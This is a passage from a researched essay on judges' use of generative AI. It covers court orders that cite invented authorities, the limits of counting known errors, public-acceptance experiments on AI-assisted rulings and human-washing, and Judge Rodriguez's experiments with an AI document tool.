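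Leaving a correct order in place, as the High Court did, spares both sides the cost of a second hearing that would probably end the same way. But it requires the higher court to supply the reasons that the trial judge should have given, and the losing party learns that a judge relied on fictions and that this made no difference to the outcome. The approach is also of little use when the law is unsettled, since there may be no obviously correct principle to replace the invented authority.

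The Vijayawada judge's reliance on AI is the clearest example of deference in the four cases, because the judge personally used the tool, believed its answer and put it in an order. In the other three cases, it is uncertain whether the judge looked at the false material closely enough to believe it.

### Why known cases cannot give an error rate

There seems to be no official count of invented material in court orders. The best-known list of AI hallucinations in litigation, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, consists mainly of decisions about filings by lawyers and people representing themselves. Even a complete list of known judicial errors would not show how common they are, because it would contain only those that someone noticed and reported:

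Known errors = actual errors × share that someone notices and reports

Suppose, for illustration, that ten faulty orders are known. If people notice and report half of all such orders, there are 20. If they report only one in 50, there are 500. To calculate an error rate, we would also need the number of orders that judges and their staff prepared with AI, which courts do not generally record. If that number were 10,000, the error rate would be 0.2% under the first assumption and 5% under the second.

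People probably report only a small share of these errors, and reporting is certainly uneven. In Mississippi, state lawyers defending a prominent law reported the errors, and in New Jersey, lawyers for a company that had lost an important motion did so. A tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database and may not know that a judge could cite a case that does not exist. The winning side usually has access to a database but little reason to complain, although the Mississippi plaintiffs did help.

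Blatant errors, such as wrong party names, are also more likely to surface than misread cases or missing precedents. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of the total number of errors or the share of each type.

It may be impossible to tell whether AI caused an error in a court order, because people made citation errors before AI existed. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to know whether Wingate's staff had used AI, News From The States reported. The public learned the answer because a senator asked and the judge replied, but most litigants cannot count on that.

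A rise in known cases would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that judges are making more errors or that lawyers have learned to check orders for them. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by checking every citation and quotation in a random sample of orders, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Comparing the results with a sample from before late 2022 would show whether such errors had become more common. These checks would still miss false statements about evidence in sealed files, and they would not identify which orders involved AI.

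### Sanctions for lawyers, remedies against judges

The Fifth Circuit has punished a lawyer for a similar error. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, decided by Chief Judge Elrod, Judge Smith and a third judge, a lawyer had used generative AI to draft most or all of a reply brief. According to 1910 and Beyond's *The Tariff Menace*, the court fined her $2,500 because she failed to check the false quotations and citations and then gave evasive explanations. It relied on a rule that lets appeals courts discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on its general power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

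An appeal is meant to correct the case, not to punish anyone. The appeals court can cancel the ruling, order a new hearing or, in rare cases, assign a new judge. Judges are also immune from claims for damages over their rulings, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office, by impeachment. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but other judges decide it, and they must dismiss complaints that merely dispute the merits of a decision.

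This protection is justified because judges who could be fined for their mistakes might start ruling to please whoever imposed the fines. But it also means that a judge who signs a faulty order suffers little beyond embarrassment, while the parties pay for the motions and appeals needed to correct it. People who bear only part of the harm from an error will check too little, as the arithmetic of checking citations showed.

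The difference between how lawyers and judges are treated is especially sharp when they have to explain an error. In September 2025, a magistrate judge in another of Wingate's cases ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief. The month before, Wingate had told the parties in the DEI case that no explanation of his own error was warranted. He later gave one in an unsworn letter meant for a senator.

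Judicial independence does not seem to require judges to withhold an explanation or remove a faulty order from the docket. A judge who stated on the docket what had gone wrong, and kept the faulty order there, clearly marked, would not be exposed to pressure over future rulings. The parties would know what to challenge, and other lawyers would know not to cite the order. Wingate told the administrative office that no applicable policy required a corrected opinion to include a note that its substance had changed. In his case, the appeals court could read the original only because the opposing lawyers had kept a copy.

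## Whether the public accepts rulings made with AI

When the Fifth Circuit took the Mississippi case away from Judge Wingate, the panel decided for itself whether a reasonable person might doubt his impartiality. Researchers have asked ordinary people related questions about courts and AI, and generally find that people dislike a machine deciding a case alone. Researchers disagree about whether people also think less of a human judge who uses AI.

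### How researchers measure acceptance

The usual method is a survey experiment. Participants read a short description of a case, called a vignette, and rate the decision, for example by scoring the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Each participant reads one of several versions, chosen at random, that differ only in who or what decides the case. Random assignment makes the groups broadly alike in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in average ratings too large to be luck must come from the wording.

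Such ratings mostly measure specific support, since they concern a single decision.

### When a machine replaces the judge

Experiments on fully automated courts provide the baseline for studies of judges who use AI. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Each read about a 25-year-old man who, depending on the version, fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail while awaiting trial on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decides the case, and both are described as highly competent. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case.

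Participants rated the procedure as less fair when an algorithm decided than when a human judge did. This difference, called the "human-AI fairness gap" in the study, was 0.47 points on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. The second figure is about a third of a standard deviation, based on the reported standard error. If we picked one person at random from each group in the second experiment, the one who had read about a human judge would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the decision-maker made no difference.

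The gap was similar for the refund, bail and sentencing cases. The type of case affected ratings more than the type of decision-maker did. With a human decision-maker, the average rating was 3.59 for the refund, 4.63 for bail and 4.97 for sentencing.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also varied whether John got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that someone could follow how each factor affected the result. The second experiment produced these average fairness ratings:

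| Procedure | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Participants thought the procedure was fairer when it included a hearing, even if the person spoke only to a computer that transcribed the words for an algorithm. The benefit was not significantly smaller than for a hearing before a human. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter where courts are too busy to hold hearings, but it compares a good automated procedure with a poor human one. When both offered the same procedure, participants still rated the human as fairer.

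To explain the gap, the researchers asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and having a voice for only 2%. If that is right, people's main objection is that machines make worse decisions, and better machines could overcome it.

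These percentages are less certain than the gap itself because the researchers did not randomise people's beliefs. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair might have given it a low accuracy score to be consistent.

### When a judge reviews the machine's recommendation

The robot court study did not test the more common arrangement, in which AI assists a human. Ric Simmons had found earlier that people were sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. The robot court researchers and two colleagues studied this arrangement in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. The cases again involved sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a hybrid procedure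 in which a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision.

Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of a talk on an earlier draft, that the vignettes also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Overall, the hybrid procedure eliminated that gap, even when the review was brief. The sample was large enough that a remaining gap of the size found in 2022 would have been hard to miss.

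This is good news for courts that want to use AI without losing public support, but Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues also see a danger. If any human review satisfies people, a court can make a flawed automated process acceptable by adding a person who barely looks at the results, a practice the researchers call human-washing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bail algorithm gets 10% of cases wrong. A judge who studies each file catches half of those errors, and a judge who spends a minute on each catches none. The first judge makes half as many mistakes as the second, but the experiments suggest that the public would rate their procedures as equally fair. A court would therefore have little reason to choose the slower review. A heavy caseload can also turn a careful review into a nominal one without anyone intending to deceive.

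Participants may not have been as indifferent to careful review as this suggests. Each read about only one procedure, so those who read about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. A newspaper report that a judge approved 200 recommendations in an afternoon might provoke a stronger reaction. People can also reasonably value a human decision-maker for reasons other than catching errors, for example because a judge, unlike an algorithm, has to answer for the decision.

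Some evidence suggests that people object when a judge leaves a decision entirely to AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans, half about bail and half about sentencing. They recruited almost equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants through the online platform Prolific. Their vignettes described a judge who relied on expertise alone, also consulted an AI tool, or relied entirely on the tool.

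| Average rating | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Words chosen to describe the decision | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

(For the last row, participants picked words from a list. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point, and each negative one, such as "biased", took one away.)

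All the differences between neighbouring columns are statistically significant. Combining AI with expertise lowered the judge's scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation on both scales, and relying fully on AI lowered them by about twice that. A judge who kept using their own expertise alongside AI avoided 56% of the loss in legitimacy and 61% of the loss in procedural justice. In the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, keeping a human in charge avoided the whole loss.

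The two scales probably understate how strongly people reacted to the decision itself. The procedural justice score, for example, averages answers to one question about this judge's decision and three about judges in general. If the vignette did not change anyone's view of judges in general, the drop of 0.09 for a judge who added AI would come entirely from the question about this decision, where the average would have fallen by 0.36. If the general answers also fell, that would be more worrying, because it would suggest that one story about AI can affect people's opinion of judges as a group. Fine and colleagues do not report results for each question separately.

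In the AI-only version, a human judge still makes the decision but simply adopts the tool's recommendation. A brief review can amount to nearly the same thing in practice. Participants clearly marked down the judge who adopted the recommendation, whereas participants in the other study did not mark down a judge who reviewed briefly. People may therefore object when they learn that a judge has left the decision to AI, but not notice when a court describes much the same thing as human review.

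### Whether race changes the answer

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues report that the hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer's summary of the draft adds that Black participants rated the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's announcement of another talk on the draft, describes a gap that persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants.

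These accounts may be compatible. People who distrust human judges have less to lose if an algorithm replaces one, so the gap between their views of human and AI judges would be smaller to begin with, and they would be less reassured to hear that a judge has the final say. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. This explanation also fits a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises. Participants generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did. None of these studies shows that distrust of judges is the cause.

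In the study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings on average (3.30, compared with 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but these averages cover all the vignettes, including those without AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race (p = 0.18). The results therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that Black participants showed greater trust and perceived fairness in "AI-augmented decisions".

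Procedural justice is more complicated, because the effect of AI depended on both race and the type of decision. Black participants gave these ratings:

| Decision | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |

For bail, participants gave the judge who relied fully on AI the lowest rating. For sentencing, they rated that judge above the one who combined AI with expertise. This could mean that they want AI to limit a judge's discretion over punishment, as Fine and colleagues suggest. But each rating comes from only about 100 people, and the difference of 0.17 between the two sentencing ratings is about twice its standard error. In a study that makes many such comparisons, a few differences of that size will appear by chance. It would take a replication to show whether the pattern is real.

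Fine and colleagues also found that people who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more, and that this association was stronger among Black participants. They conclude that endorsement by judges is critical to public trust. However, they did not randomise what participants believed about judges, so the association may arise because people who like AI assume that judges like it too.

### How much reasons help

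In the robot court study, "interpretable" meant that an outsider could trace the decision through a flowchart and see what would happen if a fact changed. A court's written reasons differ because they justify the result but do not necessarily describe how the judge reached it.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024; published in a journal in 2026), Henning and Langenbach directly tested the effect of giving reasons, with 4,250 participants and three scenarios in which a public body makes a decision. They report that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made them. The scenarios cover public decision-making in general, so the size of the effect might be different for a court, where people already expect reasons.

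This is an argument for using AI to write explanations in courts that now decide routine matters with a one-line order, because language models can draft such explanations with little effort. A short, accurate account of why a judge refused bail would help the defendant decide whether to appeal, and could make the decision more acceptable.

Generative AI also makes false explanations easy to produce. If readers are swayed by the presence of reasons they cannot check, a fluent justification will make a ruling seem fairer even when it hides a mistake. This would be a textual version of human-washing. Henning and Langenbach's results do not establish that it happens, but it would fit earlier experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

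### When AI does the clerk's work

Using a language model to research the law or draft an opinion differs from using an algorithm to recommend bail or a sentence. Fewer studies have tested how the public reacts to judges' use of language models.

The most reassuring study comes from Kenya, where the courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey of 2,246 people, representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each respondent read four short cases. In one, a rule bans riding a *bodaboda* (a bicycle or motorcycle taxi) in a shopping mall, to prevent injuries to shoppers. Martin rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court, guided by legal research, decides either that he broke the rule or that he did not.

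Some participants were told that a legal researcher had done the research, and others that "a special computer program" had. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate. The average was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. The data were about 25 times more likely under a model with no difference than under one with a difference (a Bayes factor of about 25).

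The program did slightly worse, by 0.12 points (p = 0.039), in one of the four cases, which involved a ban on sleeping in a train station. This is weak evidence of a real exception, because even if the type of researcher never mattered, four independent tests would produce at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 19% of the time.

The court's decision itself mattered much more. In the same train station case, participants rated the decision 0.81 points higher when it followed the rule's purpose instead of its literal text. In the *bodaboda* case, they preferred the literal reading by 0.29 points.

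The wording may have contributed to the null result. "A special computer program" sounds more like an established research tool than a chatbot, and nothing in the vignette suggested that it might invent a case. The phrase was also easy to overlook, and the paper reports no check of whether participants noticed it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia did include such a check for two of the details they varied, and 76% to 88% of participants remembered them correctly.

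The legal scholar and psychologist Joseph Avery reached a much gloomier conclusion in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025). He argues that law has a "halo", a term he takes from the philosopher Donald Regan. People treat the law as a source of moral guidance, let it influence their own moral views, and take it as a sign of what others consider acceptable. Avery tested whether AI weakens this halo.

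*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes an experiment in which a court interprets a statute on the use of a public park. The court either reaches its ruling through its own deliberation alone, uses AI for the research, or merely approves a ruling that AI researched and drafted. The text of the ruling is identical in all three versions.

Participants saw less moral authority in the ruling when AI had researched and drafted it. They also thought it less able to shape moral beliefs and less connected to social norms. When AI did only the research, the ruling still lost moral authority, but less of it. A parallel experiment on legislation gave similar results. Avery's essay does not report how large any of these effects were, and a statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter to a court.

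Avery concludes that "Law influenced by AI is not law as we know it", but the experiments cannot support so strong a claim. They show that people think differently about a ruling when they learn how a court produced it, which is a finding about sociological legitimacy. Whether the ruling has the authority of law is a philosophical and legal question. His other arguments, such as that a machine cannot take responsibility for its reasons, address that question more directly, but they are weaker when a human judge has examined the reasons and adopted them.

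Avery's findings may differ from the Kenyan ones partly because of the task AI performs. *Algorithms in the court* reviews earlier studies, not all of them about courts, and notes that in some, the difference in perceived fairness between humans and algorithms depended on the task. In Avery's experiment, using AI for drafting did more damage than using it for research, and the program in Kenya only did research.

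### Why the studies disagree

The studies that keep a human judge in charge differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What AI does | Comparison | What people rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues | Recommends an outcome | A human without an algorithm | Procedural fairness | No loss overall |
| *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* | Researches the law | A human researcher | Legitimacy | No loss overall |
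| Fine and colleagues | Informs a judge who also uses expertise | A judge's expertise alone | Legitimacy and procedural justice | Small loss |
| Avery | Researches, or researches and drafts | A court's own deliberation | Moral authority, moral influence and social norms | Loss, larger with drafting |

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Calculating back from the published statistics shows that the Kenyan survey cannot rule out a penalty of up to about 0.1 points. Fine and colleagues' American study found a loss in legitimacy of 0.08, so the two results are compatible in raw points. But if the general questions about judges diluted the American result, the true reaction to the decision was larger, and the Kenyan survey would probably have detected a reaction of that size.

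It does not seem to matter much whether a study asks about fairness or legitimacy. Fine and colleagues asked about both and found almost the same loss in each. Moral authority could be different, since someone can accept a ruling as fair and binding without looking to it for moral guidance. This might explain why Avery found a loss even when AI did only research.

The amount of AI use explains differences in ratings within individual studies but not between them. Fine and colleagues found that ratings fell as AI did more, as did Avery. Yet recommending a sentence seems a bigger role than researching the law, and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found no overall drop in ratings when AI recommended sentences.

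Country also cannot fully explain the difference in acceptance. Slow courts may make Kenyans more willing than Americans to accept AI, but the participants in the hybrid experiments were evidently Americans too, since the researchers divided them into Black and White, liberal and conservative. To isolate the effect of country, researchers would have to give people in both places the same vignettes.

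The comparison shown to participants is a more plausible explanation. In Kenya, both versions of the court relied on someone else's research, so the only difference was whether that someone was human. Fine and colleagues and Avery compared AI with a judge or court that needed no help. Some of the loss they found may therefore be a reaction to delegation itself, and a court might see a similar loss if people learned how much of an opinion a clerk had written. But the hybrid experiments do not fully fit this explanation, because they also compared an assisted judge with an unassisted one and found no loss.

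Most of the results fit a simpler idea, that people mind AI when the description suggests the judge is no longer deciding the case. A court "guided by" research still decides, as does a human who reviews a recommendation and has the final say, but a judge who relies fully on a tool or merely approves its draft does not seem to. The main exceptions are the small losses when a judge combined AI with expertise or used it only for research.

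One experiment could test these explanations together. It would describe a judge working alone, with a human clerk, with AI research and with an AI draft, and ask every participant about fairness, legitimacy and moral authority. The difference in ratings between the judge working alone and the judge with a clerk would measure the penalty for delegation. The difference between the clerk and AI scenarios would measure how much AI adds to that penalty.

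If public acceptance depends on how the judge's role is described, courts have a lot of control over it. The same practice could appear in a press release as "AI-assisted research with full human oversight" and in a critical news story as "judge signs order written by chatbot". The news story might reduce acceptance a good deal and the press release not at all, even though the judge did the same work. The results of an opinion poll would then depend more on its wording than on what the court did, and a disclosure rule would have to specify what courts must say about their use of AI as well as requiring them to disclose it.

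### Losing a case, obeying a ruling and hearing about a mistake

The participants in all these experiments were people with no case of their own who spent a few minutes on an invented dispute. Someone who has waited two years for a hearing and loses may care much more than these participants about whether a judge read the file, but may also care more about the result than about the use of AI.

John Smith loses in every version of the robot court vignettes, but the participants lost nothing themselves. This matters because courts depend on losers accepting decisions. Fine and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find algorithmic decisions more legitimate when the outcome favours them. If this holds in court, averaging everyone's ratings would understate the losing side's resentment.

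*For me or against me?*, a study from outside the courts, compares how people react to AI and human decisions that are favourable or unfavourable to them, and examines their behaviour as well as their attitudes. A similar court experiment could have participants argue a small claim for real money, then tell them that a judge had ruled against them, with or without AI.

Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people on the losing side more directly, though the decisions concerned public policy. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The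 result suggests that AI can make a loss easier to accept if it shows people the other side's point of view, but it is limited evidence about AI-written rulings because the AI did not decide anything.

The experiments on courts did not measure compliance either. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia argue that people might be less inclined to obey the law if they see robot judges as unfair, and they cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler that links perceived fairness to obedience. The inference is reasonable, but researchers have not tested it by observing what people do after a ruling. A fairness gap of half a point might lead to many unpaid fines or to none. Courts could compare payments, missed hearings and appeals in cases with and without AI assistance, provided the parties knew whether AI was used in their case. In Pakistan, appeals did not rise in districts where more judges had trained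 with the AI assistant, but this is evidence about acceptance only if the losing parties knew that judges were using it.

The vignettes also describe AI that works. The bail algorithm in the robot court study predicts risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", and Avery's AI produces exactly the same text as the court. No participant read about a ruling with invented plaintiffs. People might react far more strongly to such a ruling, especially if they mainly doubt the accuracy of AI judges. They might also blame the individual judge and think no less of other courts.

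Researchers could test whether news of the Mississippi order changes how people view a different court's use of AI by first showing a report about the order to half of their participants. Tracking national opinion after a real scandal would be less informative. Avery acknowledges that courts have adopted AI without any measurable decline in public trust so far, and that where trust has fallen, political polarisation often seems a better explanation. He adds that much of this use is out of public view. Confidence in the courts could therefore hold steady because people accept judges' use of AI, or because they have not heard about it.

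## What judges may hand over, and what rules courts have set

People seem to mind AI most when they think the judge is no longer deciding the case. Surveys can't show whether they are right to mind, because that is a question about normative legitimacy. Most of the disagreement is about tasks that fall between using software to correct spelling, which few people would object to, and signing an AI-generated ruling unread, which few would defend. The most disputed of these tasks is writing the reasons for a ruling.

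### Why a judge should do the reasoning

A judge who gives a reason for a ruling makes a commitment that extends to later cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out this idea in *Giving Reasons* (1995). If a judge cancels a sale because the seller hid a defect, the judge has to reach the same result for the next seller who hid a defect or explain what is different. Because a reason is more general than the decision it supports, it also covers cases that nobody has brought yet. A judge who adopts an AI-generated reason without thinking it through doesn't know how far that commitment extends.

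The parties also have a claim to a person's attention. Avery gives the example of a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. She is owed a hearing in which a person listens, weighs what she says and explains how it affected the result, even if an AI system could process her statement and apply the rules perfectly. Avery draws on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who warns that automation may reduce error but weaken legitimacy and public trust.

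American law imposes a similar duty on government officials who decide cases. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock on commission complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had capped their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse evidence, but held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that the Secretary, like a judge, should not have been questioned about how he reached his decision. The losing side can therefore rarely prove that an official breached the duty.

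Someone must also be accountable for a ruling. Higher courts can correct a judge, lawyers can persuade one, and the public can blame one. Suttle (2026) argues in *Judge Dread?* that we lose this accountability if AI models make the decisions, and that without it public power is hard to reconcile with equal citizenship.

Avery also considers whether AI can reason about law. He describes a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook, and people outside believe that the person understands Chinese. A language model might likewise produce legal reasons without understanding or endorsing them. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, doubt that human consciousness is as special as Searle's argument requires. The debate matters most for a court with no human judge. When a judge uses AI, a person still signs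 the ruling, and the question is whether that person understands and endorses the reasons in it.

One test is whether the judge could explain, without going back to the tool, why the losing side's best argument failed. A judge could pass this test after closely examining an AI draft, but might fail it after skimming a clerk's draft. The argument that judges should reason for themselves therefore counts against adopting any draft without examining it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

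One could also argue that a ruling is law because an authorised judge issued it, however the judge arrived at the words. Avery replies that this makes a ruling valid but doesn't show that it deserves acceptance. Both points seem right. The Mississippi restraining order bound the state while it was in force, though its author had apparently not checked it.

### How far the comparison with law clerks goes

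American judges already sign opinions that law clerks have drafted. If that is acceptable, an AI draft might be too, as long as the judge keeps the decision. Avery answers this objection by noting that people in his experiments saw less moral authority in a ruling even when AI did only the research, which he thinks "largely proves the objection unfounded". But none of his scenarios involved a clerk, so he can't show that people would have reacted better to one. A fall in public esteem also doesn't prove that the judge did anything wrong.

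An AI tool's draft is like a law clerk's in some important respects. The parties see neither, and the judge's signature turns either one into an order. Judges can defer too much to clerks as well as to AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, writes in *Judging AI* (2025) that judges and clerks who want to avoid legal research have always been able to copy the winning side's brief.

Browning (2025) points out that generative AI bears on several provisions of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, the American Bar Association's template for state ethics rules. One provision lets judges consult court staff if the judges make reasonable efforts to avoid facts from outside the record and still decide the case personally. A clerk can follow an instruction to use only the exhibits, but a chatbot may mix them with material from its training data, and the judge can't always tell which source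 a sentence came from.

A clerk also has a personal duty of confidentiality, must stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and can refuse to write something they think is wrong. Over a year or more, the judge learns what each clerk tends to overlook. A tool's weaknesses are harder to learn, partly because the vendor can change the underlying model. Merlin, a document search platform that Rodriguez tested, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time but now offers a choice of other models.

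If a clerk takes two weeks to write a draft, the judge has time to read the previous one. But an AI tool that takes two minutes can produce drafts faster than any judge can read them, so a court under pressure to close cases may spend less time reading them.

A clerk in Mississippi and an intern in New Jersey used AI to do their own work. A judge who relies on a clerk may therefore be relying on AI without knowing it.

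Rodriguez asked an intern and Merlin to summarise testimony about curbside voting, in which an election worker brings a ballot or voting machine to a voter who cannot easily enter the polling place. Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses. The intern, whom he had told to use one witness's testimony from one day, wrote a narrower summary that Rodriguez thought would have been more useful in an opinion. It included the witness's evidence that voting this way could take 45 minutes or more. Merlin's longer summary covered staff training and security but left that out. Every statement in it linked to a source, but the links could not show the judge what was missing. This is a single example, and Merlin had a broader task, but that detail could matter a great deal in a voting-rights case.

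### What senior UK judges would keep for themselves

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three hour-long focus groups with 12 UK judges for *Interacting with AI at Work*. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in the county court. The judges discussed which parts of their work a person must do and which AI might take over.

| Task | View expressed in the groups |
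|---|---|
| Deciding the case | Keep |
| Finding the facts at trial | Keep |
| Writing a Supreme Court judgment | Keep, according to most judges at that level |
| Setting out facts, statutes and arguments on appeal | AI could draft |
| Sentencing and the size of settlements | AI could recommend |
| Extensions of time and simple small claims | AI could perhaps decide |
| Versions of a judgment for the public or for children | AI could write |

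The judges' main reason for keeping the decision was that law involves practical judgment as well as logic. One explained that when logic leads towards a result that looks wrong, the judge's job is to notice and look for a humane alternative. Another said that decisions to take children from their families should remain human "as a matter of principle", even if AI would decide better. That objection doesn't depend on how well AI performs, though the discussions also covered the possibility that society's view might change after years of AI decisions elsewhere.

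Other objections could weaken as the technology improves. Several judges had asked chatbots about cases they knew well and received plausible but wrong answers. One had seen a tool find the right case but give the opposite of what the court had decided.

What the judges would hand over to AI depended on their court. An appeals judge usually takes the facts from the court below and can find it tedious to set them out again. For a county court judge, finding the facts is the main part of the job, because it can depend on who is telling the truth. One participant said that facts, statutes and arguments fill three-quarters of a typical English judgment, and wanted AI to write that part so that the judge only had to add a decision. This would save a lot of time, but the way a judgment states the facts and arguments can make one outcome seem natural. A judge who writes only the decision has less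 chance to notice anything the AI left out.

A Supreme Court justice said that a judicial assistant may prepare a chronology or analyse past cases, but that the justice goes back to the documents and cases when writing the judgment. Judges who treated AI output the same way would avoid much of the risk but also lose much of the time saved.

The judges disagreed about sentencing. One struggled to see any role for AI in deciding to send someone to prison. Another thought that human involvement did harm in most minor cases because it let each judge's preferences affect the sentence. One participant also hoped that AI would reduce confirmation bias in searches through evidence because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is", which is true only if the judge's question doesn't reveal the answer they expect.

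Twelve judges are too few to represent the UK judiciary, and senior judges were heavily overrepresented in this group. Only one worked in the county court, which handles most civil claims. One participant put the number of small money claims at about 1.5 million a year, most of which never reach a judge. Judges who deal with that volume might be willing to delegate more than Supreme Court justices, who sit in panels of five and have assistants.

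### Judge Rodriguez and the cost of openness

Rodriguez has been unusually open about his use of AI, and a higher court has criticized him for it, at least implicitly. He presided over a challenge to some two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. One provision makes it a crime to pay people to canvass voters in person, for or against a candidate or measure, when a mail ballot is present. In 2024 he ruled that this provision was too vague and violated free speech.

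The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling on 12 February 2026. Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, wrote that "shoddy hypothetical analysis" was not what the federal system required. In a footnote to that sentence, she noted that Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI "as an adjunct to his work" on a Texas election case, but said it was "uncertain" whether it was this one. She quoted Senator Grassley as saying that AI must not replace legal judgment, and warned that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". Judge Engelhardt, who later joined the criticism of Judge Wingate's order, was also on the panel.

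An article by Rodriguez himself would have removed the uncertainty. In *Judging AI*, he names the case and the provision and describes what he did:

1. His chambers uploaded about a thousand documents to Merlin and used it to find exhibits and testimony while researching and drafting findings.
2. He tested its summaries against his staff's and used its curbside voting summary as a starting point for locating evidence.
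3. After publishing his ruling on the canvassing provision, he asked Merlin to draft findings on the same question. He had not uploaded the ruling, so the tool could not copy it.

The first AI draft was 12 pages long, but only two or three pages were relevant. It discussed other provisions and even parties who had left the case. Merlin also applied the strict legal test the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had applied the same test, but he suspected Merlin had used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

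Rodriguez then wrote a much more detailed request and called the results "impressive". The request asked for examples of witnesses' "difficulties and confusion" in interpreting the provision, and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, so it assumed much of what the plaintiffs had to prove. Rodriguez acknowledges that he built judgments and assumptions into it. This did no harm because he had already ruled, but a judge who sent the same request before deciding would receive something close to a brief for one side. The second draft included witnesses who were unsure whether tea, parking help or T-shirts counted as payment. The Fifth Circuit later held that such doubts at the margins do not make a law unconstitutionally vague.

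Critics of the footnote focused on the order of events. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026) supports an article in which Horrigan asked how Jones could have concluded that Rodriguez outsourced his judgment. Horrigan and the site's author, Doug Austin, both disclose professional ties to Rodriguez. Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* quotes the Journal's account that Rodriguez and his clerks spent ten months on a 140-page opinion before he ran the evidence through an AI tool "out of curiosity". Zeller works for a company that advises businesses on AI.

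They are right that the Journal's account did not support the insinuation. But Rodriguez himself says that his chambers also used AI earlier, when looking for evidence. Using AI this way is very different from outsourcing a decision, though it can still affect which evidence a judge considers. He doesn't explain how much the summaries contributed to each of his rulings in the case, and he writes that he produced the canvassing ruling "in the traditional manner".

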